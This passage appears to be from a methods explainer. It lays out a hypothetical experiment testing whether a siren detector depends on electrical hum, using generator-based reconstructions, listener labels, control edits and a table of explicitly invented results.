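Before running any searches, they fix the number of clips, the settings and the measure of hum. This measure is how many decibels higher the energy is at 50, 100 and 150 Hz than at neighbouring frequencies. They then run three kinds of search, each from 200 random starts. The first uses only a size penalty. The second uses generator A, trained on the detector's own recordings, in which hum and sirens occur together. The third uses generator B, trained on recordings from other devices, in which hum is no more common with sirens than with other sounds.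 They repeat all three searches with ten untrained copies of the detector, and also run both generators without a detector.

Listeners choose one of ten labels for each finished clip without knowing how it was made. With no detector, they choose "siren" for 12% of the clips from either generator. With the untrained copies, they choose it for 13%, and the clips have no extra hum.

Finally, the engineers edit real recordings, filtering the hum out of those with sirens and adding it to those without. As a control, they filter out or add equally narrow bands at 70, 120 and 170 Hz, in case the detector reacts to any such edit. The control edits hardly change the detector's results. Before editing, the detector finds 94% of the sirens and raises a false alarm for 3% of the other recordings.

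| Invented result | Detector relies on hum | Detector relies on the siren | Detector uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average siren probability of finished clips, generator A | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Listeners choose "siren", generator A | 80% | 84% | 86% |
| Listeners choose "siren", generator B | 14% | 82% | 61% |
| Extra hum with only a size penalty | 18 dB | 0 dB | 11 dB |
| Real sirens found after removing hum | 35% | 93% | 71% |
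| False alarms after adding hum | 78% | 4% | 22% |

The results with generator A are nearly the same in all three columns. Generator A produces convincing sirens even for a detector that relies on hum, because the search favours hum and the generator has learned to add a siren to it. With generator B, the sirens disappear. The difference between 14% and 12% could easily be chance, since each set has only 200 clips.

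The edits to real recordings deserve the most weight because they test the engineers' question directly. The reconstructions help the engineers choose which edit to try, which would matter more if nobody had suspected the hum. If the size-penalty search produced a strong hum but the edits didn't change the detector's output, the detector would respond to hum in strange sounds without depending on it in street recordings, and the engineers would have no reason to replace the training data.

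Conversely, the edits may change the detector's output even though no reconstruction contains hum. To find out whether the search can reveal such a fault, the engineers could train two new detectors, one with hum added to every siren clip and one with hum equally common in all classes. They would use the same edits to confirm that only the first detector relies on hum, then run the search on both. If the search returns hum only for the first detector, it can find this fault. If it returns hum for neither, a clean-sounding siren reconstructed from the city's detector is no reason to trust that detector.
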